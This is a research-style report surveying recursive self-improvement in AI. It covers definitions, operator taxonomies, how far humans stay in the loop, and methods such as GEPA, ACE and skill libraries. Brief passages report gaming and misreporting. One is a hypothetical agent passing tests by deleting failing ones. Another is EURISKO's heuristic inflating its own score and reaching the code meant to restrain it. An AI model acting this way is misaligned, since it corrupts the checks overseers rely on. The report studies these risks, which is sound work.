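# Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: How Systems Change Themselves and How Ready Governance Is

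## What counts as a self-improving AI system

A self-improving AI system takes part in changing itself, keeps some of the changes, and then runs on the result. In *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), the improved system also carries out the next round of changes, so one gain may make later gains easier. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, for most of that time as theory. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 research papers from 2024 to 2026 and concludes that parts of the process are now ordinary engineering: AI systems revise their own answers, train on data they generated, and rewrite the software that runs them. The papers use many overlapping terms for this (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve), which obscure large differences in what changes.

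### A coding agent that edits its own instructions

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an online shop. The agent edits two files and runs the project's tests. Most of them fail because they need a database that isn't running. The agent traces the cause but runs out of time to finish the job. Before it stops, it adds the line "Start the database before running the tests" to a text file that it reads at the start of every job. The next day it reads the line, starts the database, and completes a similar job.

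The *model* in this story is a trained neural network. Its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training, determine how it responds to any input, and they are the same on both days. The *agent* is that model run in a loop with tools and memory: it observes, acts, and continues until the task is done. By Chen and colleagues' definition, a model that someone calls once for one answer is not an agent. The *harness* is everything around the model that makes it an agent: instructions, tools, memory, and the code that connects them. The instruction file is part of the harness. A *skill* would be too. It is a stored procedure that the agent can load and reuse, such as a short script that starts the database, runs the tests and shuts everything down again. Both people and the agent can open and edit a harness like any other set of files, which is why Chen and colleagues regard harness edits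 as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

The remaining part is the *evaluator*, which scores a piece of work or a proposed change. It can be a test suite, a proof checker, a second model acting as judge, or a person. In the example, the test suite scored the bug fix, but nothing scored the new line in the instruction file. The line happened to help, but the agent could as easily have misread the failure, written down bad advice, and followed it the next day.

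### Three tests

An AI system is self-improving if it helped produce a change to itself, the change persists after the task that prompted it, and the changed system carries out the next round of changes. Routine activities such as a program retrying a failed step or a company training a model are not self-improvement in any useful sense.

| Case | System helped produce the change | Change persists | Changed system carries out the next round |
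|---|---|---|---|
| Redrafted answer | Yes | No | No |
| Saved note | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent loads the note when it next edits its own files |
| Rewritten tool | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent uses the tool to make further changes |
| New model, ordinary training | No | Yes | No |
| New model, built with an older model's help | In part | Yes | Only if it helps build the one after |

A model may criticise its own draft and write a much better one, but its weights and harness stay the same, so the next user gets the same system. Chen and colleagues found that how long a change lasts depends on what is changed: a refined output is gone when the episode ends, an update a system makes to its weights during use lasts for a session, and changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely.

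The saved note meets all three conditions, but it only weakly meets the one about the next round, because a line about databases helps the agent run tests but not write better instructions. A line such as "check new advice against the last ten failures before adding it here" would change how the agent makes its later changes. The same distinction applies to tools. A faster tool for testing payments helps with the shop, while a better tool for searching old logs helps the agent find its own mistakes.

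The word "helped" is hard to apply to a newly trained model, because help comes in degrees and there is no obvious threshold. In the simplest kind of training, engineers choose the data and the goal, an algorithm adjusts the weights, and no earlier model is involved. In much current training, the model writes practice answers, a checker scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the good ones more likely. Chen and colleagues count training on self-generated data as self-improvement, but a stricter reader could credit the improvement to the engineers who built the training loop.

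### Weak and strong, bounded and open-ended

A change can meet all three conditions and still make the system worse. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) distinguishes three levels of change. In *self-modification*, a program alters its own code without getting any better, as computer viruses do to escape detection. An agent that fills its instruction file with useless advice is at the same level. In *weak* self-improvement, a program gets better at its task by a fixed method, and the gains shrink once it has found the easy ones. *Strong*, or recursive, self-improvement requires a system that "gets better at getting better", and Yampolskiy reports the theory that its gains would grow over time. Buying more memory does not qualify because it only scales the system up, but designing a faster kind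 of memory might.

One of Yampolskiy's examples, a program that makes other programs faster and is then run on its own source code, shows how far apart the weak and strong levels are. To use illustrative figures, the first pass might speed it up by 20 per cent and the second by 3 per cent, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The program stops improving even though it helps produce each change, keeps it, and carries out the next round in its improved form. Wen (2026) makes the general point in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey that shares this report's main title, that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement.

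In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working example of the strong kind. In July 2026, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, still placed virtually all systems built on language models at the weak level and judged that no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong one. Wen wrote in September that systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that no study establishes gains that reliably accelerate. These views are compatible because Yampolskiy's strong level requires both a better method of improvement and ever-larger gains, and a system could have the better method but still run into diminishing returns.

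Chen and colleagues divide the field differently, by what the system is allowed to change. In *bounded* improvement, a fixed evaluator outside the system scores the results. The coding agent is bounded as long as it can edit its instructions but not the shop's tests, and anyone can measure whether it is getting better. In *open-ended* improvement, the system can also change the criteria or the process of improvement, with no fixed external standard. An agent that can edit the tests could pass them all by deleting the ones that fail. An agent that rewrites its own procedure for making changes, while an outside test still scores the results, doesn't fit clearly into either category. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the survey study bounded improvement.

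### One phrase, two uses

People use "recursive self-improvement" for two different activities. In the first, an agent alters itself while somebody is using it, as the coding agent does. This takes moments and changes the harness wherever the agent is running. In the second, an AI company uses its current models to help build the next ones. This produces a new set of weights and involves many engineers along the way.

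Most of the recent public discussion is about AI companies. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows the subject on his blog, describes RSI as AI systems helping to train their successors. METR (2026), which assesses the risks of advanced AI, uses the term for economic models of how AI may speed up AI research. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving AI*, uses it for the efforts of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the term "erupted on social media" after Anthropic published figures on its engineers' output.

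Those figures appeared in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Favaro and Clark define recursive self-improvement strictly, as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add that "we are not there yet". The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, uses a looser definition in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, in which a system becomes able to improve its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it meaningfully more capable, and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. By that standard, recursive self-improvement is already emerging inside the leading companies, and the institute expects it to build up gradually, with no single breakthrough.

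The two organisations largely agree on the facts, and Anthropic also reports that it delegates a growing share of AI development to its models. They disagree about when the term begins to apply, and both definitions have drawbacks. Under Anthropic's definition, a company could hand over nearly all of the work, keep a few people to choose research directions, and truthfully say that recursive self-improvement had not happened. The institute's definition would include that company, but its limits are unclear because programmers have long used software to write better software. The institute concedes that there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development.

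Neither definition fits the coding agent. It is far from designing a successor, and one line about databases does not make it meaningfully more capable, though a thousand such lines might.

### From Good's argument to an engineering problem

The classic argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He therefore expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines.

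The last step of Good's argument needs more support than he gave it. A machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, and if each generation adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first. Yampolskiy notes that the philosopher David Chalmers, who recast the argument as a mathematical induction, had to assume a "proportionality thesis" that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. That assumption fails for the program that speeds up its own code. Good was also more guarded than short quotations suggest. In the longer passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good says the machine is the last invention humanity needs to make only if it is "docile enough" to explain how to control it. He also says in that passage that such a machine will more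 probably than not be built within the twentieth century.

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built EURISKO as a small-scale attempt at recursion. His earlier program, AM, explored mathematics using several hundred hand-written *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that AM's share of worthwhile concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10 per cent as it moved from sets into arithmetic and number theory, where its rules no longer fitted. To address this, Lenat stored EURISKO's heuristics in the same format as every other concept, so that the program could apply heuristics to heuristics.

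Lenat (1983) describes one such round in *EURISKO*. A rule had worked well many times, which triggered another rule for generalising it. The program replaced an AND in the first rule's conditions with an OR. The new version was flagged as potentially relevant far more often, but was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new rules that would each have prevented the mistake. One of them, which prohibited that substitution in a rule's conditions, stayed in the program permanently. EURISKO had helped produce the change, kept it, and used it in later rounds.

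EURISKO relied on a great deal of human help. Its fleets won the national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981 and 1982, and Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%. When EURISKO edited its own control code directly, it always introduced bugs. In the most telling failure, a new heuristic's score climbed almost to the maximum because, as Lenat eventually found, it added its own name to the list of discoverers after other rules made valuable conjectures. Safeguards were hard to build because the rules could reach any code he might write to stop them, so he eventually put a small layer of code beyond the program's reach. A few years later, Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that the promise of AM had come to nothing, as no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

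Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about a "seed AI" that expands its own capacity to improve, and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving the rewrite beneficial. By April 2026, the subject had a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Rio de Janeiro, with Schmidhuber among the organisers. On the workshop site, the organisers called recursive self-improvement "a concrete systems problem" and invited papers on topics such as regression risk and rollback (returning a system to an earlier version) (ICLR, 2026). In the abstract on the ICLR site, they wrote that they cared about loops that "actually get better" and can be shown to. They refused AI-generated papers but accepted AI-generated experiments and demonstrations if authors disclosed them.

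### Whose self?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio objects that the "self" in "self-improvement" has no clear meaning. What a system appears able to do depends on which components are counted as part of it, and something has to provide a signal that one version is better than another. Programming readily provides this signal because code either passes its tests or fails them. Salvaggio doubts that skill at checkable tasks brings the other abilities a system would need to keep improving itself, and compares a fully closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

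Yampolskiy raised a related question in 2015: if strong self-improvement replaces most of a program's code, in what sense is the result still the same program? He suggested avoiding the question by treating such a system as one that builds a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

The three conditions work well enough for Yampolskiy's puzzle because they depend on a traceable link from each version to the next, which can exist even when a program produces a replacement that keeps none of its code. They are less useful for Salvaggio's because they don't specify which system to apply them to. If the system is the model alone, the coding agent's note changes nothing, since the weights are the same. If the system is the agent, the note changes the system itself. If the system is a whole AI company, including its staff, it easily qualifies, as does any toolmaker that uses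 its own tools. Yampolskiy called improvement by mixed teams of people and AI "indirect", and doubted that it was *self*-improvement at all while the people stayed as they were.

The source of the signal also remains open. In the coding example, it came from tests written by the shop's programmers, not by the agent or the company that built it.

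## The parts of an improvement operator, and how operators are classified

Two agents that rewrite their own code can otherwise have little in common. One might test each change on hundreds of tasks and reject most changes, while the other keeps every change it makes. To describe both in the same terms, *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a round of self-improvement into three steps and nine design choices. The whole procedure is an *improvement operator*. It takes the current system, proposes a change, tests it, and returns the system that the next round starts from.

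### One round, step by step

Call the system at the start of a round *A*ₜ, where *t* is the number of the round. It has two parts:

*A*ₜ = (*M*ₜ, *H*ₜ)

*M*ₜ is the model with its weights. *H*ₜ is the harness, which Zhou and colleagues split into tools, context, memory, skills and code. *Context* is the text the harness puts together for a single model call, including the instructions, task and relevant history. *Memory* holds information outside the current context that the agent can look up later.

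The round begins with *P*, for proposing, which uses the current system to build a candidate, *Ã*ₜ. The candidate is a complete alternative version of the system, not just the edit. *F*, for feedback, inspects the candidate or runs it, and returns it together with the evidence, *f*ₜ, such as a test result or a written assessment. *R*, for retention, takes the current system, the candidate and the evidence, and settles which version goes into the next round:

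*A*ₜ₊₁ = *R*(*A*ₜ, *F*(*P*(*A*ₜ)))

The formula is read from the inside out. Zhou and colleagues write *U* for the whole round and *D* for the list of nine choices that distinguish one method from another.

In the online-shop example, the agent carried out *P* when it added the line about the database to its instructions. It skipped *F*, and its *R* was to keep the line regardless. A more careful agent would rerun ten old jobs with the new line in place and keep it only if at least as many passed as before.

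The formula does not guarantee improvement, since *R* can keep a worse system. The process is recursive because *P* works with whatever *A*ₜ contains, including tools and skills the agent kept from earlier rounds.

### The nine design choices

A method can change the model's weights, or it can leave them fixed and change the context, memory, skills or harness code. Zhou and colleagues add a category for things such as data strategies and experiment settings. Many methods change several parts together. Hyperagents, for example, can edit code, instructions and memory, including the code that proposes the edits.

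The change can come from the agent itself, from a separate role that reads the agent's records, or from both. Zhou and colleagues call these *self*, *teacher* and *joint*. Roughly two thirds of the about 100 methods in their catalogue carry only the teacher label, so in most of what is called self-improvement, one component edits another. The two roles may run on the same model, which makes Salvaggio's question about the "self" even harder to answer. Assigning the labels also takes some judgement. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding agent that rewrites its own program, counts as joint. Two close relatives also grow a tree of edited coding agents, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine counts as self and SIFT counts as teacher.

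Versions can descend from one another in three ways. In *sequential* improvement, each version replaces the last. In a *tree*, old versions stay in an archive and any of them can become the parent of a new one, so the search can abandon a line of versions that stops improving. In a *graph*, a new version draws on several earlier ones. The Mendel Gödel Machine, for example, compares how agents from two separate lines handled the same task and uses the difference to guide its next edit. A faulty change is harder to trace in a graph because it can reach a later version by more than one route.

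Three of the choices concern when improvement happens and how widely its results apply. Improvement can happen *offline*, in a separate phase before anyone uses the system, or *online*, during use. Agent Workflow Memory, which learns reusable procedures for web tasks, can do both. It collects procedures from training examples and then adds to them as it works through new tasks. An update can follow a single action, a particular event such as a failure, a complete attempt at a task, or a batch of attempts. The result may be *general*, for reuse across many kinds of task, or *specialised* to one family of tasks.

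Feedback has a source and a form. Zhou and colleagues list six sources: examples with reference answers, standard benchmarks, the environment the agent acts in, programs that check results, other models, and people. The catalogue lists people as a source for only five methods. The form can be a score or guidance. When a judge gives a draft three out of five and explains why, the rating is a score and the explanation is guidance. A score can be used to rank two candidates, but it doesn't show what to fix.

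The last choice is the *acceptance rule*, which determines from the evidence whether to keep a change. Some rules only check that the changed part works, for instance that the code compiles. Others use the result on one task, an aggregate benchmark score, or several measures together, such as performance and cost. Designer-RSI, a method for improving a graphic-design agent, replays old cases with and without a new skill, and accepts the skill if at least one case improves and it detects no regression on the others. Roughly a quarter of the methods in the catalogue can keep changes with no such test.

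These choices interact. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that searches for research papers by date and keeps failing. It finds that its logs omit the details of each request, so it edits its logging code to record them. From the next failure, it learns that the search tool rejects its date format, and it repairs the format. Because the logging edit fixed nothing on its own, Ecdysis, a method that keeps a new harness only when its overall training score rises, would have discarded the edit and lost the evidence for the repair. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving credit to edits that help with later repairs, but they don't settle how to measure that help. Under a looser rule, an agent that may keep changes with no immediate benefit can also accumulate useless ones.

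The table shows the nine choices for DGM, GEPA and SEAL. GEPA rewrites an agent's instructions, and SEAL trains a model on material the model wrote itself.

| Design choice | GEPA | DGM | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part that changes | Context | Harness code and context | Weights |
| Who forms the change | Teacher | Joint | Self |
| How versions descend | Graph | Tree | Sequential |
| When | Offline | Offline | Offline |
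| How often | After a batch | After a batch | After a batch |
| Range of reuse | Specialised | General | General |
| Source of feedback | Examples, checking programs, other models | Benchmarks, checking programs | Examples |
| Form of feedback | Scores, reference answers, execution records | Scores, execution records | Scores, reference answers |
| Acceptance rule | Benchmark score | Several measures | Benchmark score |

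All three improve in batches before use. The coding agent, by contrast, wrote its note alone while working, in response to one failure, and kept it without testing it.

The nine choices describe a method's design, but not its results, cost or required permissions. For example, MOSS, which rewrites an agent's source code after failures in use, requires a person's consent before it installs a fix. The catalogue records that person as a source of feedback but has no separate category for their power to refuse the fix.

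### Past versions and lasting changes

Zhou and colleagues' formula takes only the current system as its input and treats descent from older versions as a setting. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, put the history into the operator itself. In shortened form:

*A*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₜ, *E*)

Here *E* is whatever the agent produces by working on its tasks, such as records of its attempts, critiques or proposed edits. *U* uses *E* and all versions so far to produce the next one, which suits methods such as DGM that go back to an archive of earlier versions. Ren and colleagues also divide an agent into its weights, θ, and its harness, Σ, which they call the *scaffold*. They keep both separate from the agent's temporary state, such as its plan for the current task, so a redrafted answer falls outside their definition too.

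Ren and colleagues also distinguish two ways an agent can change itself. It can edit its scaffold directly, or a training procedure can adjust its weights using data from its behaviour. They treat a skill as a stored update to the agent that it can reuse, so skills can belong to either category. If a skill is a routine for changing the agent, such as one for writing new tools, an agent that improves the skill improves part of its own improvement operator.

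In this compact notation, *U* includes the decision to keep a change, so the formula cannot be used to distinguish an agent that tests every edit from one that tests none.

### Changing the procedure for making changes

In Zhou and colleagues' formula, neither *U* nor *D* carries a round number, so the design stays the same from start to finish. A system that rewrites its own acceptance rule fits awkwardly. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, allow for that case with a numbered *improver*:

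*X*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = *I*⁽ᵏ⁾(*X*⁽ᵏ⁾; *Φ*⁽ᵏ⁾)

*X* is the thing that changes, *Φ* is the feedback, *k* is the version number, and *I* is the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. *X* can be an output, the model, the harness, the environment or the improver itself. The environment includes practice tasks and simulated worlds. A system that sets itself harder exercises as it gets better changes its environment, even while its files and weights stay the same. In Zhou and colleagues' classification, such a change fits only under "other".

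The second half of Liu and colleagues' scheme sorts feedback by whether it is driven by people, the environment, AI judges, or feedback mechanisms that themselves change over time. Because the scheme lists the improver separately, it is easy to see whether a system has changed how it improves, as Yampolskiy's strong level requires, or only what it can do. The scheme is less informative about control, because the improver includes both proposing a change and approving it.

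*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) turns the same distinction into five levels, modelled on the levels of driving automation:

1. People make every change.
2. The system suggests changes, and people validate and apply them.
3. The system proposes, applies and validates changes by a fixed procedure.
4. The system can also rewrite that procedure, within a bounded domain.
5. The same ability carries over to broad and changing domains.

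Only levels four and five count as recursive. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) uses nearly the same threshold, counting improvement as recursive once the accepted changes alter the operator or the range of changes it can find. Zhou and colleagues require only that the system make a lasting change to itself and then build on it. An agent that steadily improves its skills by a fixed routine is therefore recursive by their definition but stays at level three on the scale of levels, so whether "recursive" systems already exist depends on the definition used.

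### How far people stay involved

*Loop closure* is how far the cycle of proposing, testing and adopting changes runs without human review. Chen and colleagues use it as one of the two axes in their survey and distinguish three degrees. With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews each change. With a *human on the loop*, the system generates the signal for improvement automatically, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a *closed loop*, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review.

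The other axis is what improves: the system's behaviour during use, the model through training, the evaluator, or the process of AI research. Combining the two axes gives twelve cells. Chen and colleagues consider a closed loop that improves its own evaluator the most consequential, because such a system changes the criteria for its own improvement.

The five levels in *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* combine who approves a change with whether the improvement procedure itself can change, while Chen and colleagues classify the two separately. Suppose an agent proposes a new acceptance rule for itself and an engineer approves it. Under the five levels, this is assisted improvement, the same as a suggestion to reword a prompt. On Chen and colleagues' grid, it is a change to the evaluator with a human in the loop, which describes more clearly what the engineer approved.

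Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both axes of the grid take the objective as given. One axis shows what improves and the other shows who checks it against the current criterion, but neither shows whether that criterion is still the right one. A loop can have accurate feedback and steady gains while pursuing a goal that no longer matters. They propose using deliberately stale objectives to test whether a system detects this, and report that no such benchmark exists. The grid also splits up a single system's history, so a system that improves its outputs, then its evaluator and then its research methods appears in three unconnected cells.

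The call for papers at ICLR's *AI with Recursive Self-Improvement* workshop uses six overlapping "lenses" instead of a grid: what changes, when, how, where the system operates, safety and security, and evaluation. Unlike the formulas, the lenses include the setting, such as a website, game, robot, laboratory or business, and the risk that a change makes the system worse over a long period. No lens covers who proposes or approves a change.

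### What the 1,250 papers can show

To build their corpus, Chen and colleagues searched preprints from 2024 to 2026 for seven themes and kept 871 papers. They then added 379 papers on subjects the search had covered thinly, including evaluators and training during use.

| What the papers are about | Papers | Share posted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement during use | 393 | 74% |
| Improvement through training | 340 | 69% |
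| Evaluators | 318 | 82% |
| Automated AI research | 139 | 76% |
| Theory, limits and safety | 60 | 57% |

The growth appears even in the original search, which found fewer than ten papers a quarter in early 2024 and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. The proportions are less reliable. Chen and colleagues call the corpus a sample, not a census. Their search favoured recent and busy topics, and they searched specifically for papers on evaluators, which raises that count. About 54 of the 379 added papers are only loosely related to the subject. They did most of the sorting with simple rules, and one person corrected the results.

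Theory, limits and safety make up fewer than one paper in twenty, and Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the categories differ so much in size. Researchers may prefer subjects such as code and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. An experiment on redrafting answers needs only paid access to a model, while automated research can need a large laboratory's computers. Work on theory and governance also doesn't produce benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues present these reasons as hypotheses, and their data can't show which are correct.

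Chen and colleagues find that nearly all of the papers keep a human on the loop, meaning that the signal is automatic and people audit the outcomes. This fits with the rarity of human feedback in Zhou and colleagues' catalogue, since people can audit a finished system without scoring each change. But the finding is less certain than the category counts, because Chen and colleagues don't tally the papers by degree of loop closure. It is also weak evidence about how companies run the same methods in their products, because people audit the outcomes of almost any published experiment when they study the results before writing them up. The corpus also misses whatever AI companies don't publish, which Chen and colleagues expect to include the most advanced work.

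### Why the changed part comes first

All of these schemes include what changes, although they divide it differently. What changes is also among the easier facts to establish from outside, since anyone with access can compare a system's files and weights before and after. It also affects who can make the change, because anyone who runs an agent can let it edit a text file, but changing the weights requires access to them and a training run. Ren and colleagues find that scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse, while weight changes require more resources and have more stable, wide-ranging effects.

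The risk of a change may depend as much on how far it spreads as on which part it alters. Yang proposes ranking the risks in the same order as the parts, from low for redrafted outputs, through memory and skills, to high for weights and higher still for the improvement procedure. This ranking comes from a design proposal not backed by experiments, and Chen and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. They argue that a company can roll back a bad weight update, but a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads to other agents.

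The next three sections therefore cover changes to instructions, memory and skills, then to the agent's code, and then to the model's weights. They are ordered by how deep the change is, not by how dangerous it is. Methods that change several parts at once don't fit in a single place in this order. The acceptance rule follows in a separate section because every change needs one. Successor models come after that because they replace the system instead of editing it.

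## Changing instructions, memory and skills

Many improvement operators edit the instructions, notes or short programs that a model reads, but not its weights. The earliest ones only asked the model to improve its own answer.

### Redrafting an answer

Self-Refine and Reflexion both appeared in 2023. In Self-Refine, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft, revises it, and repeats the process. Reflexion uses a similar process for agents. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a note on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Chen and colleagues credit both methods with establishing the loop of generating, criticising and revising.

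When a model critiques its own work, the weaknesses that caused an error may also keep it from noticing the error. Jie Huang and colleagues found that models without outside feedback largely failed to correct their own reasoning, and that asking them to try could make their answers worse.

Later work has mostly narrowed this result without overturning it. Chen and colleagues describe an analysis which found that unaided self-correction still helps somewhat when a model rechecks an explicit requirement, but helps less when it revisits open-ended reasoning. A study of literary translation, with nine models and seven language pairs, found that redrafting improved fluency, style and terminology. Faithfulness to the original improved less, and less consistently, and the redrafts moved towards the reviser's own writing habits instead of correcting the draft's errors.

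Two 2026 papers that measured self-correction directly also found little or no benefit. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found that self-refinement scored below a single step-by-step answer while using more compute. *Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) reports only marginal gains from self-reflection, compared with 9 to 15 points from sampling several answers and taking the most common one. But Wunderlich and colleagues used Llama 3.1, which is now an old model, and the other paper limits its conclusion to smaller models without reasoning training, so neither shows how well current models check their own work.

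Outside feedback helps a model much more than rereading its own work. A failing test gives the model a case where its program is definitely wrong, which rereading may never reveal. But part of the apparent benefit comes from trying again. Chen and colleagues describe a controlled experiment that separates the effect of feedback from those of resampling, tidier formatting and extra compute, all of which inflate the benefit in simpler comparisons. They also find that almost every new system bases its critique on something external, such as running the code or consulting a solver. They think this has made the systems less autonomous but more reliable.

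### Evolving an instruction: GEPA

If the same mistake keeps coming back, it makes more sense to fix the instruction behind it than to fix each answer. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, automates this. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems that make one or more model calls, each with its own instruction. The user supplies practice tasks, a way to score results, and a budget of trial runs. GEPA reserves some of the tasks for comparing candidates and learns from the rest. It then repeats these steps:

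1. Pick a candidate from the pool, which at first holds only the original system.
2. Run it on a handful of practice tasks. Record the traces (the model's reasoning, tool calls and outputs), the scores, and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Show a model the current instruction for one of the calls, together with the traces and feedback, and have it write a better instruction.
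4. Run the same handful of tasks again, and discard the new version unless its average score has risen.
5. Score a surviving version on all the reserved tasks and add it to the pool, with a record of its parent.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the reserved tasks.

The traces are the main reason to expect GEPA to learn from few runs. Reinforcement learning typically reduces a whole run to one number, whereas a trace can show, for example, that the agent searched for the wrong thing at the second step.

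The choice in step 1 keeps the pool varied. For each reserved task, GEPA finds the candidates with the top score. It drops a candidate if another scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. It then picks one of the rest at random, with each candidate's chance proportional to the number of tasks it leads on. Suppose one instruction leads on six tasks out of ten and another leads on the other four. GEPA builds on the second about 40% of the time, even if its average is lower. A search that always built on the candidate with the best average would lose whatever the second had got right about those four tasks. GEPA can also merge candidates, combining useful changes from different lines of descent.

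One of the test systems answers questions that need two rounds of searching. Its original instruction for the second search was a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version is about a page long and explains that the first search usually covers only part of the question, so the second should look for what is missing. In the example it gives, the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the second should search for the region.

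Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the weights, on six tasks using Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO used 24,000 trial runs. GEPA used up to 35 times fewer and beat GRPO by 6% on average and by up to 20%. Across all benchmarks and models, GEPA's total gain was 13%, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, the leading earlier method for optimising instructions.

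These results are good evidence that text is an efficient way to learn when runs are expensive, but weaker evidence that editing text beats training in general. Agrawal and colleagues report that other projects give GRPO up to hundreds of thousands of runs, and a small model may gain more from a detailed instruction than a large one would.

### Growing a playbook: ACE and ReasoningBank

An agent that keeps learning on the job accumulates written advice, and the simplest way to maintain it is to have the model rewrite all of it after each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can make an agent less accurate. The agent it studied used an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. After 60 steps, the agent's notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and its accuracy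 was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse*. It is a single case, but any model that rewrites a long document can drop part of it, and nothing in the procedure restores what is lost. They also describe a slower problem, *brevity bias*, in which repeated optimisation drifts towards short, generic advice such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". They count GEPA among the methods that favour brevity, although its search instruction is a page long.

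Their alternative, ACE, never rewrites the whole document. It keeps a playbook of separate entries, each holding one strategy, fact or common mistake. Every entry has an identifier and two counters, for how often it has helped and how often it has done harm. The work is split between three roles:

- The *Generator* attempts the task with the playbook in its context and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
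- The *Reflector* reads the attempt and extracts lessons from what worked and what failed.
- The *Curator* turns the lessons into a small set of new or corrected entries.

Ordinary code, not a model, then merges these entries into the playbook. It adds new ones at the end and updates existing ones in place, so a bad update can damage a few entries but can't wipe out the rest. ACE also compares entries by meaning and removes near-duplicates, either after each update or only when the playbook no longer fits in the model's context.

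ACE beat strong alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones, and it cut the time spent adapting by 86.9%. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, filled all three roles, so the gains did not come from a stronger model teaching a weaker one. ACE also worked without correct answers to learn from, using signals such as whether the agent's code ran. Unlike GEPA, ACE as Zhang and colleagues describe it doesn't rerun tasks before accepting an entry. It relies on later use to show whether the entry helps, and the counters tally marks made by the same model that followed the advice.

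ReasoningBank, which Zhou and colleagues list among the online methods, keeps its lessons in a memory outside the context and looks them up when they are relevant. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and the system extracts a general strategy from it either way. According to *ReasoningBank* (2025), the stored strategies improve results and reduce repeated exploration. They work especially well when the agent makes several varied attempts at the same task, because comparing the attempts shows which choices mattered. The judge is again the weak point, because if it mistakes a failure for a success, the system stores the wrong lesson as a strategy to follow.

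### Skill libraries

Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, introduced the skill library. It saved what it learned to do as small programs and combined them into more complex ones. Today a skill is usually a folder with one file that holds its name, a short description and the instructions. The folder may also contain scripts and reference material. The agent at first sees only the name and description and opens the rest if the skill looks relevant, so a good skill with a vague description may never be used.

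*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million shared skills across public and partner collections, up from 37,000 in January 2026, and rated their average quality at 6.2 out of 12. It then tested agents on 87 professional tasks, with and without skills written by people. The skills were allowed to explain how to do a type of work but not to give the answer to a particular task. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points, and every combination improved. An earlier edition of the benchmark, summarised in *SoK* (2026), found nearly the same gain, 16.2 points. Both figures are optimistic for everyday use, because the benchmark used skills from the top quarter for quality.

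Skills that models wrote for themselves did not help. In the earlier edition, they lowered the pass rate by 1.3 points, which is close to no effect. In the current edition, Li and colleagues had three agents write skills in one session and use them in a fresh one. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without skills.

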